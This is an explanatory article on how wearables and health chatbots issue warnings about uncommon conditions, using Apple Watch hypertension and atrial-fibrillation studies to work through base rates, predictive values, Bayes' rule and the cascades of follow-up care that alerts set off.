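# How consumer AI should warn people about unlikely but serious health problems

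## What are these warnings, and who sends them?

A consumer health warning is a message from a watch, ring, phone app or chatbot saying that its user may have a health problem or should seek care. Makers usually call it a notification or an alert. People used to get this kind of news mostly from a clinician, who had a reason to run the test and could explain the result. Now software also delivers it, often to people who feel well and often about conditions that few of them have. Failing to warn a sick person can be fatal, but warning healthy people worries them, costs them money and lengthens the queue at the emergency department.

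*Are EDs bombarded with Apple Watch Afib alerts?* (Fiore, 2022) describes the case of Paul Chernoff, an information technology director in his early sixties. In June 2022 he was on a Zoom call when his Apple Watch alerted him to a pulse of 142 beats a minute and possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. He felt fine, but a family friend who was a physician thought a trip to the emergency department couldn't hurt, so he went. The doctors there confirmed the arrhythmia, saw that his blood pressure was low and admitted him. The next day a cardiologist read his history, noticed that low blood pressure was normal for him, and said he would have advised against going to the hospital. Chernoff had no major risk factors for stroke, and the arrhythmia was gone two days after his stay. The cardiologist suggested he turn off the watch's atrial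 fibrillation detection.

The watch was right, and Chernoff was content to have paid about $150 and found a cardiologist. But he had felt well, and the correct detection put him in a hospital bed he did not need. Gregory Marcus, a heart rhythm specialist whom Fiore interviewed, said that an episode of atrial fibrillation is not by itself an emergency, but Chernoff had no way of knowing that.

### Four kinds of warning

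Chernoff's alert came from passive monitoring, which only requires the wearer to keep a watch or ring on. The device collects sensor readings in the background, an algorithm turns them into a score, and the device notifies the wearer when the score crosses a preset threshold. This process can be slow. For example, the hypertension feature that Apple (2025) describes averages its scores over 30 days before comparing them with the threshold.

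A chatbot gives its warnings as part of an answer. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a collection of test cases for medical chatbots, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" In May 2026, ChatGPT's reply began by suggesting that the user sit down and sip water. It then advised calling 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other signs, such as chest pain or trouble walking. Next it listed more common causes, such as dehydration and poor sleep, and it ended with the questions that would have shown which of this advice applied. Hua and colleagues don't dispute the medical content, but they argue that the questions should have come first, because the reply leaves a dizzy person to work out whether the warning is meant for them.

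Other warnings come from an assistant that reads test results or medical records. US law now requires immediate online access to medical records, so patients often see a result before speaking to a doctor. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results* describes Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explain an imaging study. She took its list of possible interpretations to her follow-up appointment and found that it improved the discussion.

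In a column that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes giving an early version of ChatGPT's health feature 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from his watch, then asking it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further test to prove the grade wrong. According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), the grade changed each time he uploaded the same data, although the chatbot's response included the caveat that it was based on watch data alone. The F named no disease, but it still worked as a warning. Fowler "freaked out", went for a run and wrote to his doctor.

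The last kind of warning is based on what someone writes to a chatbot, not on a measurement. A system scans the text for signs of a mental health crisis, such as suicidal thinking, and the chatbot responds with, say, a helpline number or a suggestion to call someone close. The user may have come to talk about something else. The public also has doubts about using chatbots for mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought they do more to help.

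### Warnings people asked for and warnings they did not

Someone who types a symptom into a chatbot already suspects that something is wrong, and a good answer can reduce that worry. Chernoff, however, was not worried until he got a warning from his watch.

The two situations also differ in the base rate, the share of people being checked who have the condition. Heart disease is more common among people who ask about chest pain than among watch wearers, most of whom have no symptoms on a given day. An equally accurate detector will therefore be right more often when it warns the people who asked.

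Then there is the matter of questions. A watch has its sensor and whatever the wearer entered at set-up, and it could not have learned that Chernoff's low blood pressure was normal for him. A chatbot can ask. If the dizzy user goes on to mention weakness on one side of the body, Hua and colleagues point out, the case becomes an emergency; if the user had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, with no danger signs, brief advice on self-care might be enough. In effect each answer moves the person into a narrower group with a base rate of its own. (Whether chatbots do ask when they should is another matter, and tests of their triage are not encouraging on it.)

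The line between the two is blurring. In July 2026 OpenAI opened its health feature to US users generally, letting them connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early testing more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the section built for them. So the chatbot can now, with the user's permission, draw on connected data in any conversation, and someone who asks where to eat could end up reading about a lab result. Crisis detection also falls between the two. The user starts the conversation but does not ask about the problem the warning addresses, and the chatbot can ask a follow-up question.

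### The basic terms, in a group of 1,000

Suppose a watch checks 1,000 people for a condition that 20 of them have. The numbers are invented, but a decent detector might do this:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not warned | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get a warning, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't get one, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The 49 warnings sent to people without the condition are false alarms, and the 2 people with the condition who got no warning are missed cases.

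Sensitivity and specificity each describe one column of the table, but a person who gets a warning is in the top row and wants to know how many people in that row are ill. Of the 67 people there, 18 are ill, or about 27%.

The warning threshold is the score or probability above which the system warns. Lowering it may let the watch catch one or both of the missed cases, but would cause more than 49 false alarms. Raising it would reduce false alarms, but the watch might miss more cases. A watch's threshold is a number that somebody chose. A chatbot answering in free text usually has no such number. Its threshold is implicit in how its developers trained it, and a change of wording can be enough to shift it.

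Calibration applies to systems that give a probability that someone has a health problem. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the problem occurs, so that about 2 in 100 of the cases it rates at 2% turn out to be real. Calibration is separate from sensitivity, and a system can rank sick people above healthy ones quite reliably while still giving probabilities that are far too high.

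### What a clinician has and a user lacks

Sean McGann, an emergency physician in Philadelphia, told Fiore how he uses watch data. Palpitations are among the most common complaints he sees and "could mean anything". If a patient's electrocardiogram is now normal but the watch recorded 150 beats per minute for ten minutes during the palpitations, he is more inclined to refer the patient to cardiology or send them home with a monitor. If the watch recorded nothing unusual, he is less suspicious. McGann can consider the reading alongside other evidence, with a hospital monitor in the room and specialists to call on, but a person at home may have only the reading. High blood pressure is a partial exception, because anyone with a cuff can check it.

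Most users also lack the training to interpret a result. Hua and colleagues cite a rather old national assessment, published in 2006, in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic skills or less. But in a May 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 56% of adults felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as did 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly (KFF, 2026). The poll measured people's confidence, which may have little to do with how often they are right.

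Users may also not know which facts matter. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Andrew Bean, an Oxford researcher who studied people consulting chatbots about invented medical scenarios, described two participants given the same scenario, in which the condition was life-threatening. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out and got advice to take aspirin and stay home. Bean said doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient would not think to mention.

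A person who gets a warning may also have nobody to turn to. Chernoff had a physician among his family's friends and a brother with the same arrhythmia, but most people can't count on that much help. Among people who use AI for health information, 19% told KFF in March 2026 that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they used it, and 18% that they had no regular provider. "Ask your doctor" is of little use to them. These figures are also the best argument for letting chatbots give warnings at all. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the tools' advice is "substantially better than nothing". For a person with no access to care, it is right to compare the advice with nothing. Chernoff, who had good insurance, might have done better by calling his own doctor.

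### How many people use these products

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year. The later KFF poll, from May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a June 2026 survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% ever do so. Their breakdown by reason is more useful for designing warnings: 25% of adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, about one in five to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. That last group is roughly 40 million people, whose decision to seek care may depend partly on how a chatbot words its reply.

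OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. It includes people preparing for an appointment or planning a healthier routine, so the number who have received anything like a warning will be far smaller. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot that gives a rough idea of the proportion. Nearly one in five conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

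For watches, the better figure is how many wearers ever get an alert. Drawing on a research review, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that fewer than 1% of Americans with a wearable health device receive an urgent alert, though some 3% to 5% of wearers over 65 get one for an irregular rhythm. More than 100 million people reportedly owned an Apple Watch by 2022, and even half of one percent of 100 million is 500,000 people. The same review estimated that about 20% of the alerts are false, a much lower share than in the invented watch example above. But atrial fibrillation is fairly common at the ages when most of these alerts arrive, and an equally accurate watch would produce a larger share of false alerts for a rarer condition.

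### What a maker has to decide

Developers of these products have to decide when a warning should appear. Apple, for example, set the threshold of its hypertension feature to favour specificity, accepting missed cases to reduce false alarms. Chatbot developers face the same choice but have no single threshold to adjust. They make that trade-off through training and instructions, whether or not they think of it as setting a threshold.

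The maker also has to decide what the message says about how likely the problem is and what to do next. McGann would advise someone with an atrial fibrillation alert and no symptoms to call their primary care doctor and ask about next steps, such as an electrocardiogram in the office. If Chernoff's alert had included that advice, he might have spent the night at home.

It is hard to find out whether warnings help after a product is released, because a maker can count the alerts it sends far more easily than it can learn which recipients were ill, and some of these products are sold as wellness aids that no regulator has cleared as medical devices. When Fiore asked in 2022 how arrhythmia alerts were affecting emergency departments, there were no hard data, only doctors' impressions. Data on chatbots were similarly lacking in 2026. Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes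 patients' access to their records, told Scientific American, "I don't think we have any idea how well it works for average patients."

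## Why are most warnings about rare conditions false?

When a condition is rare, almost everyone a watch or chatbot checks is free of it. Even a good detector wrongly flags a few per cent of those healthy people, and these false alarms can easily outnumber the people who have the condition. The share of warnings that are true depends only on the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. It is easy to calculate, but those three numbers are often hard to find. Apple's hypertension feature is a useful first example because the company checked its alerts against blood pressure cuffs.

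### Counting the people Apple warned

In Apple's trial, 2,229 adults never diagnosed with hypertension wore a watch for 30 days and took their blood pressure at home with a cuff twice a day. Of the 1,863 who supplied enough data to be analyzed, 585 had hypertension according to the cuff (an average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower one) and 1,278 did not. The watch warned 241 of the 585, a sensitivity of 41.2%. (*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the count as 214, but its figure of 41.2% fits only 241.) The watch sent false alarms to 99 of the 1,278 people without hypertension and no warning to the other 1,179, a specificity of 92.3%.

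That makes 340 warnings, of which 241, or 70.9%, were true. This share is called the positive predictive value.

Of the 99 false alarms, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but just below the cut-off. The watch wrongly warned 17% of people in that range, compared with under 5% of people with normal blood pressure. Some of those 53 may have been glad to know their blood pressure was elevated.

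Japan's device regulator, PMDA, reviewed the same trial using slightly different counts. Its *Review Summary* (2026) puts the predictive value at 70.8% and lists the goals set before the trial as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If a feature had only just met those goals, about 58% of its warnings to the same people would have been correct.

### Bayes' rule

The same sum works for any group if shares replace the counts. The people who get a true warning are the base rate times the sensitivity. Those who get a false one are everybody else, times the share of healthy people the system wrongly warns, which is one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the first quantity divided by the total:

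PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

This is Bayes' rule applied to a test with two possible results. In Apple's trial, the base rate was 585 in 1,863, or 31.4%. True warnings therefore went to 0.412 × 0.314, or 12.9%, of participants, and false warnings went to 0.077 × 0.686, or 5.3%. Together that is 18.2%, and dividing 12.9 by 18.2 gives 71% again.

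A second version of the rule is easier to do in one's head. It uses odds, the number of people with the condition for each person without it:

odds after a warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times as often the system warns a sick person as a healthy one. For Apple's feature it is 0.412 ÷ 0.077, or 5.35. The odds that a person in the trial had the condition were 585 to 1,278, or about 0.46 to 1. Multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 that a warning is correct, which is again 71%.

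This form of the rule separates the detector's effect from the person's starting odds. An alert multiplies the odds of illness by about five, so whether the wearer is probably ill depends on what those odds were before the watch recorded anything.

### What the alert means for different people

Apple recruited some of the trial's participants because they were at raised risk, so the trial's base rate may not match the country's. To account for this, Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues applied the trial's sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey from 2017 to 2020, including only adults who would be eligible to use the feature. They published the results as a research letter in the medical journal JAMA in February 2026. HealthDay's *Apple Watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* (2026) reports that 69.1% of people who got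 an alert would have hypertension, and 79.0% of those who got none would not. Working backwards, those two figures imply a base rate of about 29%.

The averages conceal a good deal of variation. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* gives the estimated chance of hypertension in several groups:

| Adults with no diagnosis | Before any result | After an alert | With no alert |
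|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

The alert is right about half the time for wearers under 30 and four times in five for wearers aged 60, even though the watch, the algorithm and the wording of the message are the same.

The real gap between the ages is probably somewhat narrower than the table shows. Its figures all fit a single likelihood ratio, but Apple found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in people aged 60 and over. The extra false alarms change the ratio more than the extra detections do, so an alert is likely to be weaker evidence in an older person than these figures imply, and stronger evidence in a younger one.

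This is a favourable case because hypertension is one of the most common conditions a watch could look for. Even among eligible adults under 30, about one in seven has it.

### The same detector on a rarer condition

Suppose a detector with exactly the same sensitivity and specificity looked for something less common. No real detector would transfer so neatly from one disease to another, but holding its accuracy fixed shows what the base rate does by itself. In a group of 100,000 people:

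| Base rate | People with the condition | True warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4% (Apple's trial) | 31,400 | 12,937 | 5,282 | 71% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,120 | 6,930 | 37% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 412 | 7,623 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 41 | 7,692 | 0.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes below the second row, because the number of healthy people can't grow much more, but the number of true warnings keeps falling. About 19 in 20 warnings are false at a base rate of 1%, and about 199 in 200 at 0.1%.

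Raising the detector's specificity would help much more than raising its sensitivity. If it caught every case at a 1% base rate, its predictive value would rise only from 5% to about 12%. For half of the warnings to be true at that base rate, false alarms among the 99,000 healthy people would have to fall to 412, the number of true warnings, which requires a specificity of about 99.6%. At a 0.1% base rate, the required specificity is 99.96%.

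In November 2026, Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced a smartwatch system that, like Apple's, looks for signs of hypertension. In a validation group of 196 people, its sensitivity was 65.8% and its specificity 90%, according to 赵 (2026), in *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, a Chinese news report on the study. The reference was 24-hour monitoring with a cuff, so the result is not directly comparable with Apple's. A detector with this sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 6% of its warnings about a condition with a 1% base rate. An ordinary cuff measurement in a clinic, which uses no AI, would do slightly worse, with a sensitivity of 55.3% and the same specificity against the same reference.

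The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Apple's feature as equivalent to an existing product, Viz HCM, which reads hospital electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a rare thickening of the heart muscle. FDA (2025) lists a specificity of 99.1% and a sensitivity of 68.4% for Viz HCM, both far better than the watch's. Its likelihood ratio is about 76, compared with 5.35 for the watch. But FDA (2025) assumes that only 2 people in 1,000 have the disease, and at that base rate the predictive value is 13.7%, which means that about 86% of positive results would be false.

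Viz HCM is a prescription tool for clinicians, who can order a scan and explain why. An equally accurate detector worn on the wrist would send consumers who hadn't asked to be checked about six false alarms for every true one.

### Checking the same person again and again

So far each person has had one check, but Apple's feature makes a new assessment every 30 days for as long as the owner wears the watch. In each 30-day window, it wrongly warns 7.7% of people without hypertension. If the windows were independent, the chance of getting through twelve of them without a false alarm would be 0.923¹², or about 38%. The other 62% of wearers without hypertension would get at least one false alarm within a year.

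A healthy person whose pulse looks like that of someone with hypertension this month will probably have a similar pulse next month, so the monthly results are not independent. If the resemblance never changed, the same 7.7% of healthy people would get a false warning every month, and no other healthy person ever would. The true share of healthy people who get at least one false warning must therefore be between 7.7% and the 62% that independent results would give.

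FDA's document also describes a two-year study that covered six of these windows. Of 187 people without hypertension, 13.6% got at least one false alarm. If false alarms in different windows were independent, 38% would have, so the errors mostly fall on the same people. Most people who got a false alarm got it in the first month. The estimate is rough because the study was small, but its whole confidence interval (about 7% to 20%) is well below 38%. Repeated windows also give the watch more chances to detect hypertension it missed earlier, so the predictive value won't necessarily fall in proportion to the rise in false alarms.

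Other devices do worse. The Omron Heart Study gave older adults in Japan who had hypertension a home monitor that records an electrocardiogram. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* reports that over three months, 1,700 of 3,820 participants, nearly half, got at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation. Physicians who read the recordings confirmed it in 220 people, about 13% of those notified, even though atrial fibrillation is fairly common in this group.

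### Checking for many conditions at once

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of conditions checked. In September 2026, Google added Pixel Watch features that follow trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance and assess breathing during sleep (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*). If, for illustration, three such checks each wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people and their errors were independent, 14% of healthy wearers would get at least one false flag. With ten checks, 40% would. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten checks, each would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

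Assuming that the three checks are independent also overstates how many people get flagged. All three use data from the same wrist, and high blood pressure, insulin resistance and disturbed breathing in sleep tend to occur together, so one person may get several flags while another gets none. Even so, every condition a maker adds brings its own false alarms, and the rarer the condition, the fewer true warnings it adds.

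An assistant that mentions every abnormal laboratory result will give many healthy people false warnings, even if it reports the numbers accurately. Laboratories commonly set a test's normal range to include the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it by design. On a panel of 20 unrelated tests, about 64% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal value, and the assistant would worry most healthy users who had that panel.

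### Why the Apple Heart Study has two answers

The largest test of the watch's other well-known warning, for an irregular pulse, produced two seemingly contradictory figures. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) followed 419,297 people who reported no history of atrial fibrillation, for a median of 117 days. The watch notified 2,161 of them, or 0.52%. A notification led to a video consultation, after which the researchers could post the participant a patch that records an electrocardiogram for up to a week. Only 450 people returned a patch with usable data. Atrial fibrillation showed up on 34% of those patches, yet the study also reports a positive predictive value of 0.84.

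The 34% is the share of notified participants whose week of patch recording later found atrial fibrillation. Participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification, and in its early stages the arrhythmia often comes and goes. A person could therefore have had it when the watch sent the alert but have a normal rhythm during the week of recording. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), by several heart rhythm societies, gives this as a possible reason for the low figure.

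The 0.84 comes from participants who got another notification while they were wearing the patch. In 84% of these cases, the patch recorded atrial fibrillation at the same time. The watch is therefore fairly good at recognising the rhythm while it is happening.

The chance that a first alert is correct most likely lies between these two figures. The 34% is probably too low, for the reason just given, and the 0.84 is probably too high because it comes from people whom the watch had already notified once. A third of them had atrial fibrillation on the patch, a far higher rate than in the general public. Bayes' rule implies that a smaller share of the same detector's first alerts to ordinary wearers would be correct. Only about a fifth of notified people returned a usable patch, so it is hard to say where in that range the true value lies. The previous section's estimate that about 20% of urgent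 alerts are false is close to the more favorable figure.

Among participants aged 65 and over, the patch found atrial fibrillation in 35%, practically the same as overall, even though the condition is much more common in older people and their alerts should therefore be right more often. The interval around that figure is wide (27% to 43%), so the true share could be higher. Older people may also have more of the other irregular heartbeats that can trigger a false alert, which would lower specificity as the base rate rises.

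The study also shows how repetition can reduce false alarms. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The watch examines one minute of pulse every two hours. If the pulse is irregular, it starts sampling every 15 minutes, and it notifies the wearer only when five out of six samples are irregular. A single irregular sample matched atrial fibrillation on the patch 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a full notification. This means the watch can easily miss an episode shorter than about an hour, because it waits for repeated irregular samples.

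Results from other studies of irregular-pulse warnings vary widely. *Wearable health monitoring* (Hudock, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese study of Huawei watches in which 262 of the 424 people notified went for follow-up. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 227 of those 262, or 87%. If nobody who skipped follow-up had it, the share would be 54% of everyone notified. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes 86 people in Michigan who reported an irregular-rhythm notification, mostly from a blood pressure cuff. Five of them had atrial fibrillation. The studies differed in devices, ages, and the timing and method of follow-up, so a predictive value is hard to interpret without those details.

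### A sensitive test for a weak heart

Smartwatches could soon check for conditions well beyond heart rhythm problems. Kwon, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Smartwatch ECG for Heart Failure-Reduced Ejection Fraction Detection*, tested an AI system that reads a watch's electrocardiogram for signs of weak pumping, where the heart's main chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. They tested it on 755 hospital patients who had a heart ultrasound on the same day. The ultrasound showed that 39 of them had the condition.

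With recordings from an Apple Watch, the system identified 37 of the 39 patients whose hearts pumped too weakly, a sensitivity of 94.9%. Its specificity was 82.0%, so it also flagged about 129 of the 716 patients whose hearts pumped well enough. Its positive predictive value was 0.22, which means almost four out of five warnings were false.

These results came from a hospital, where doctors had some reason to scan the patients' hearts and 5% of those patients had the condition. If 1% of ordinary wearers had it and the test worked equally well at home, about 5% of its warnings would be true. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), a review of such tests, cites this low predictive value as a reason to consider prevalence and confirmatory testing before using them for screening. Rarity also leaves researchers with few cases on which to measure a test's accuracy. In a later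 study described in the review, patients recorded their own watch electrocardiograms outside the clinic, but only 16 of the 421 participants had a weak heart, which left wide uncertainty about the system's accuracy.

### What it means when no warning comes

People can also wrongly assume that no warning means they are healthy. Apple's feature missed 344 of the 585 people with hypertension in its trial, or 59%, including 46% of the more severe cases. According to the clearance document, "The absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Apple includes a similar reminder during set-up.

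The negative predictive value is the share of unwarned people who do not have the condition. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it is 79% nationally for the watch's hypertension alerts. About 71% of eligible adults have no hypertension to begin with, so a month without an alert lowers a person's chance of having it only a little. For someone over 60, the chance falls from 45% to 34%, so about one in three wearers of that age who get no alert still have a condition that needs treatment or at least monitoring. In an email to MedTech Dive, Cohen wrote that people who get no alert should take only modest comfort from it, especially if they are older or at higher risk.

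When a condition is rare, the negative predictive value is nearly always very high, and it is even less informative about how well a detector works. At a base rate of 0.1%, 99.94% of the people the Apple-like detector does not warn are free of the condition, but a watch with no detector would score 99.9%. The detector misses 59 of every 100 people who have the condition, which barely lowers the negative predictive value because there are so many more healthy people.

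The likelihood ratio is also a better guide when there is no warning. In that case, it is the share of sick people who get no warning divided by the share of healthy people who get none. Apple's feature has a ratio of 0.64, so getting no alert cuts the odds of hypertension by about a third. Kwon and colleagues' heart test has a ratio of about 0.06, so a clear result cuts the odds to about a sixteenth of what they were. The heart test is therefore rather good at ruling the condition out, at least in a hospital, even though most of its warnings were wrong. Most of Apple's alerts are right, but getting no alert is only weak evidence that a person doesn't have hypertension.

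Nobody can do even this calculation properly for irregular-pulse warnings, because it requires the sensitivity. Johnson and colleagues point out that none of the large studies measured sensitivity across all their participants, because only people who got a notification were given a patch. The closest estimate comes from a study of Fitbit devices. Among people whose patch recorded atrial fibrillation, only 67.6% had a notification at the time, and the device had already flagged all of them once. Watches also stop sampling when the wearer is moving or the strap is loose, so the lack of a notification sometimes means only that the watch was not taking readings.

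A cuff or a patch can show that a watch's alert was false, but the absence of an alert prompts no such check. Cohen and colleagues worry that not getting an alert will discourage some people with undiagnosed hypertension from getting screened at all. US guidelines recommend a blood pressure check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults with no additional risk factors. The lack of an alert is no reason to skip one.

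## What happens to people after a false or uncertain warning?

Many people who get a health warning do nothing about it. Others see a doctor, who may order a test. If the result is unclear, another test may follow. Doctors call this chain a cascade. Some cascades lead to a diagnosis that prevents a stroke. Others end months later when doctors find nothing wrong, and a few injure someone who was healthy.

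### How one test leads to another

A healthy 50-year-old's watch might report a possible irregular heart rhythm. She worries for a few days, then sees her doctor, who records a normal electrocardiogram (ECG). Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal ECG doesn't rule it out, and the doctor sends her home with a patch that records her heart for a week. The patch finds no atrial fibrillation but picks up some extra beats. Many healthy people have these, but they occasionally indicate a heart muscle problem, so she has an ultrasound. The person reading it notices a spot on her liver at the edge of the picture. It is probably a harmless cyst, but she could have a scan to make sure. If the scan is unclear, someone may suggest a biopsy, which carries a small risk of bleeding.

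Each of these steps is sensible on its own. Doctors rarely hear about it when they order an unnecessary test, but they may never forget missing a cancer. Chernoff's hospital stay came about in a similar way, partly because of a blood pressure reading that was normal for him.

Follow-up tests also produce false alarms. Johnson and colleagues estimated the results if everyone with an irregular-pulse notification wore a patch for a week. About 8% of people would get a false positive from the patch if AI alone analyzed the recordings, compared with about 3% with human technicians. A false positive at this stage matters more than one from the watch because it can lead to treatment. The usual treatment for people at raised risk of stroke is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. Someone without the arrhythmia would take on that bleeding risk without any benefit.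 In *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026) note that a pulse notification should never be the sole basis for starting these drugs; a physician has to see the rhythm on an ECG first.

A quick expert reading can also prevent a cascade of follow-up tests. Stump and colleagues describe a person with no symptoms whose Samsung watch labelled an ECG as atrial fibrillation. The person sent the recording to an online clinic in Basel. A specialist there saw a normal rhythm with one extra beat, and no further tests were needed.

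### Cascades that researchers have counted

The best measurements of cascades come from ordinary medicine. A 2019 study led by Ishani Ganguli at Harvard examined older Americans on Medicare who had cataract surgery and no known heart disease. The operation is so safe that guidelines advise against a routine ECG beforehand, but about 12,400 of the 110,000 patients had one anyway. Of these, 16% went on to have at least one visit, test, treatment or new diagnosis that the ECG may have prompted. Some would have had these without the ECG, so Ganguli's team compared them with patients who didn't have one, and estimated that the ECG led to between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients. Medicare was paying about $3.3 million a year for the ECGs and up to $35 million a year for the care that followed.

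Insurance claims can't show which of those extra events helped patients. In another 2019 study, Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 376 US physicians about cascades after incidental findings, which are abnormalities found by a test done for another reason. Nearly all had seen cascades that found nothing useful, but 91% had also seen at least one that found something important and treatable. About two-thirds had seen a cascade harm a patient psychologically, 58% had seen one cause financial strain and 16% had seen one cause physical harm. These percentages count doctors who have ever seen such a case, so they can't tell us much about how often cascades cause harm.

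Whole-body MRI, which several companies sell directly to healthy people, is the closest thing to a watch that checks for everything. Robert and Thomas Kwee's 2019 review, *Whole-body MRI for preventive health screening*, pooled studies of 5,373 people without symptoms. About 32% had at least one finding that needed follow-up because it was either serious or too unclear to dismiss. In 2023 the American College of Radiology said it knew of no evidence that such scans prolong life.

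### What people do after a watch warning

Three months after their notification, 57% of the Apple Heart Study participants who answered a survey had contacted a health care provider outside the study. Providers had recommended further tests to 36% of them and a specialist to 33%, and had prescribed a new medication to 28%. The study had already offered these participants a free video consultation, so the survey may understate how many people would contact their own doctor without that offer. It could also overstate the number, because people who answer surveys are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

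The Omron study of home heart monitors in Japan shows what people do when left to themselves. The app advised anyone with an alert to consult a physician, and nobody followed up with a call or a reminder. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* traces what they reported over the next three months:

| Step | People | Share of those alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Received an alert | 1,700 | 100% |
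| Visited a health care facility because of it | 399 | 23.5% |
| Had further tests | 289 | 17.0% |
| Received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | 35 | 2.1% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 18 | 1.1% |

That is about eleven visits for each diagnosis. Among the 175 people who gave a usable date, the median time from the first alert to the visit was 28 days.

Only about 13% of the people alerted had confirmed atrial fibrillation, so most of those who stayed home had received a false alarm. The table is therefore weak evidence that people ignore good advice. Their behaviour also shows some judgment. People with alerts on two consecutive days had about twice the odds of going to a doctor, and those who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds.

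Palpitations are a poor guide, though, because atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms, and people without symptoms can still have a stroke. Cardiologists read the recordings only after the three months were over, and the results were not passed on. An estimated 105 of the 220 people with confirmed atrial fibrillation still had no diagnosis after a year. The estimate is rough because 44 of the 220 never returned the final questionnaire. Even so, many people with atrial fibrillation remained undiagnosed after the alert, which also sent hundreds of people without it to a doctor.

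Kirk Wyatt and colleagues (2020) searched about five months of Mayo Clinic records and found 264 patients who had mentioned an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. Only 41 of them clearly described an automatic alert; many of the others seem to have checked their heart rate themselves and been concerned by it. The visits led to a heart diagnosis that called for action in 30 of the 264 patients (11%), including 6 of the 41 with an alert. More than a fifth of the patients had already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, so some of them learned nothing new from the watch. The review covers only people who sought care, so it can't show how many others had abnormal readings and did not.

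### Worry, and how long it lasts

*Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* (Karregat, Vooijs and colleagues, 2025) is a Dutch interview study of 18 patients who had worn an ECG watch for a week because of palpitations. Two of them got a warning of a possible arrhythmia. One called the out-of-hours doctor. The other, a 71-year-old man, felt some anxiety but put his racing heart down to stress and waited. The researchers had told participants to wait unless their symptoms needed attention. Normal results reassured people, while recordings that the watch couldn't interpret left some of them feeling insecure. One participant disliked waiting until the end of the week for a professional to look at the recordings and wondering in the meantime "if it was something serious or not".

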